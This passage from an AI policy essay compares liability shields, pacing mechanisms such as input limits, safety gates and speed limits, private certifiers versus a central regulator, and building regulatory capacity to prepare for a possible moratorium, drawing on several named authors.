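Economists disagree about whether companies that meet a safety standard should be shielded from liability. In Shavell's model, a company should usually meet the standard and remain liable, because it knows about risks the regulator can't see. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, assume that courts make mistakes. Unpredictable verdicts discourage firms from entering a market or innovating, which harms society if it gains more from the innovation than the firm does. Setting safety standards beforehand can reduce this uncertainty, and the theory offers some support for shielding firms that meet them. The argument is reasonable for everyday uses of AI with large public benefits,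 but much weaker for a race towards more dangerous models, where the firm may gain more than society does.

Liability and waiting periods fit together better, since liability mainly restrains releases and a waiting period mainly restrains research.

Leicht thinks pacing can last only if it combines input limits, safety gates and speed limits in sequence. He considers every available mechanism flawed, so he would not depend on any one of them. Input limits would be a natural place to start because they are fairly easy to measure. The other two would take longer to prepare, since gates need trustworthy tests and speed limits need a trustworthy measure of progress. He also argues that a moderate slowdown could help people who want AI to advance quickly, by preventing their worst outcome, a crackdown close to nationalisation. He thinks politicians are most likely to order such a crackdown if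 progress gets far ahead of them.

### A central regulator or private certifiers

Most of these combinations assume a government body competent to run them. Ball doubts such a body would exist, and prefers competing private certifiers licensed by the government. He worries that regulators tend to defer to the companies they regulate, because the companies know more. He is at least as worried that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could lobby a general AI regulator to protect their jobs, for example by asking it to require that a licensed professional review an AI's work. He thinks elected legislators should settle such disputes openly.

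He also has practical objections. Government agencies adopt new technology slowly, and anyone overseeing AI will need to use it. Congress may not fund oversight even when both parties support it. His example is the office that enforces export controls on AI chips, which has too little money and outdated computer systems. Companies may also be reluctant to give trade secrets to an agency that could use them in a prosecution.

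The events of June 2026 support part of this. The Commerce Department, which contains that office, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models but published no standard for judging them. Lack of money evidently doesn't stop a government from acting, and may only make it act crudely. But a private certifier can't order a halt, and a developer that dislikes its conditions can decline to join. In *Threading the Needle*, Leicht saw limits to applying Ball's proposal to transformative AI and to settings dominated by national security, where loss of control would probably belong. Private certifiers look more useful for ordinary misuse, where several standards can compete and a bad one does limited damage.

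A narrow agency would avoid some of Ball's concerns. A teachers' union, for example, would have little reason to lobby an agency that could only check compute records and waiting periods at a few companies.

### Replacing a moratorium or preparing for one

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to build up their ability to regulate AI without regulating it heavily yet. They recommend reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, testing capacity, better security for model weights and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They expect this to cost taxpayers some money and companies very little. They want governments to start now because such institutions take years to build, and waiting for evidence that justifies strict rules might leave too little time to build them.

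Disclosure and audits fit this plan well and would make a later moratorium easier to enforce. An inspector who already knows where a company's chips are and what they are used for can check that they have stopped running. The AI Futures Project similarly wants to start with pacing inside the US and extend it to international coordination. Liability does much less to prepare for a halt, although lawsuits can uncover useful documents.

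Preparation has a political risk. felipecalerof acknowledges the worry that a government with the authority to slow AI would use that authority even where another policy was better. He also gives the opposite argument, that a weak limit adopted early would be easier to accept and could get tighter as evidence arrived. A law could set up compute records and inspections now but require a further vote before anyone used them to stop development. But Congress might then take months to hold the vote, which is a long time if AI is already doing most of the research.

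Speed limits can temporarily take the place of a moratorium, since a pause is the strictest speed limit. felipecalerof suggests that the best policy may be to slow down as AI nears dangerous capabilities, pause for a time, and then let progress resume slowly. A regulator with adjustable compute caps could do all of this under one law.
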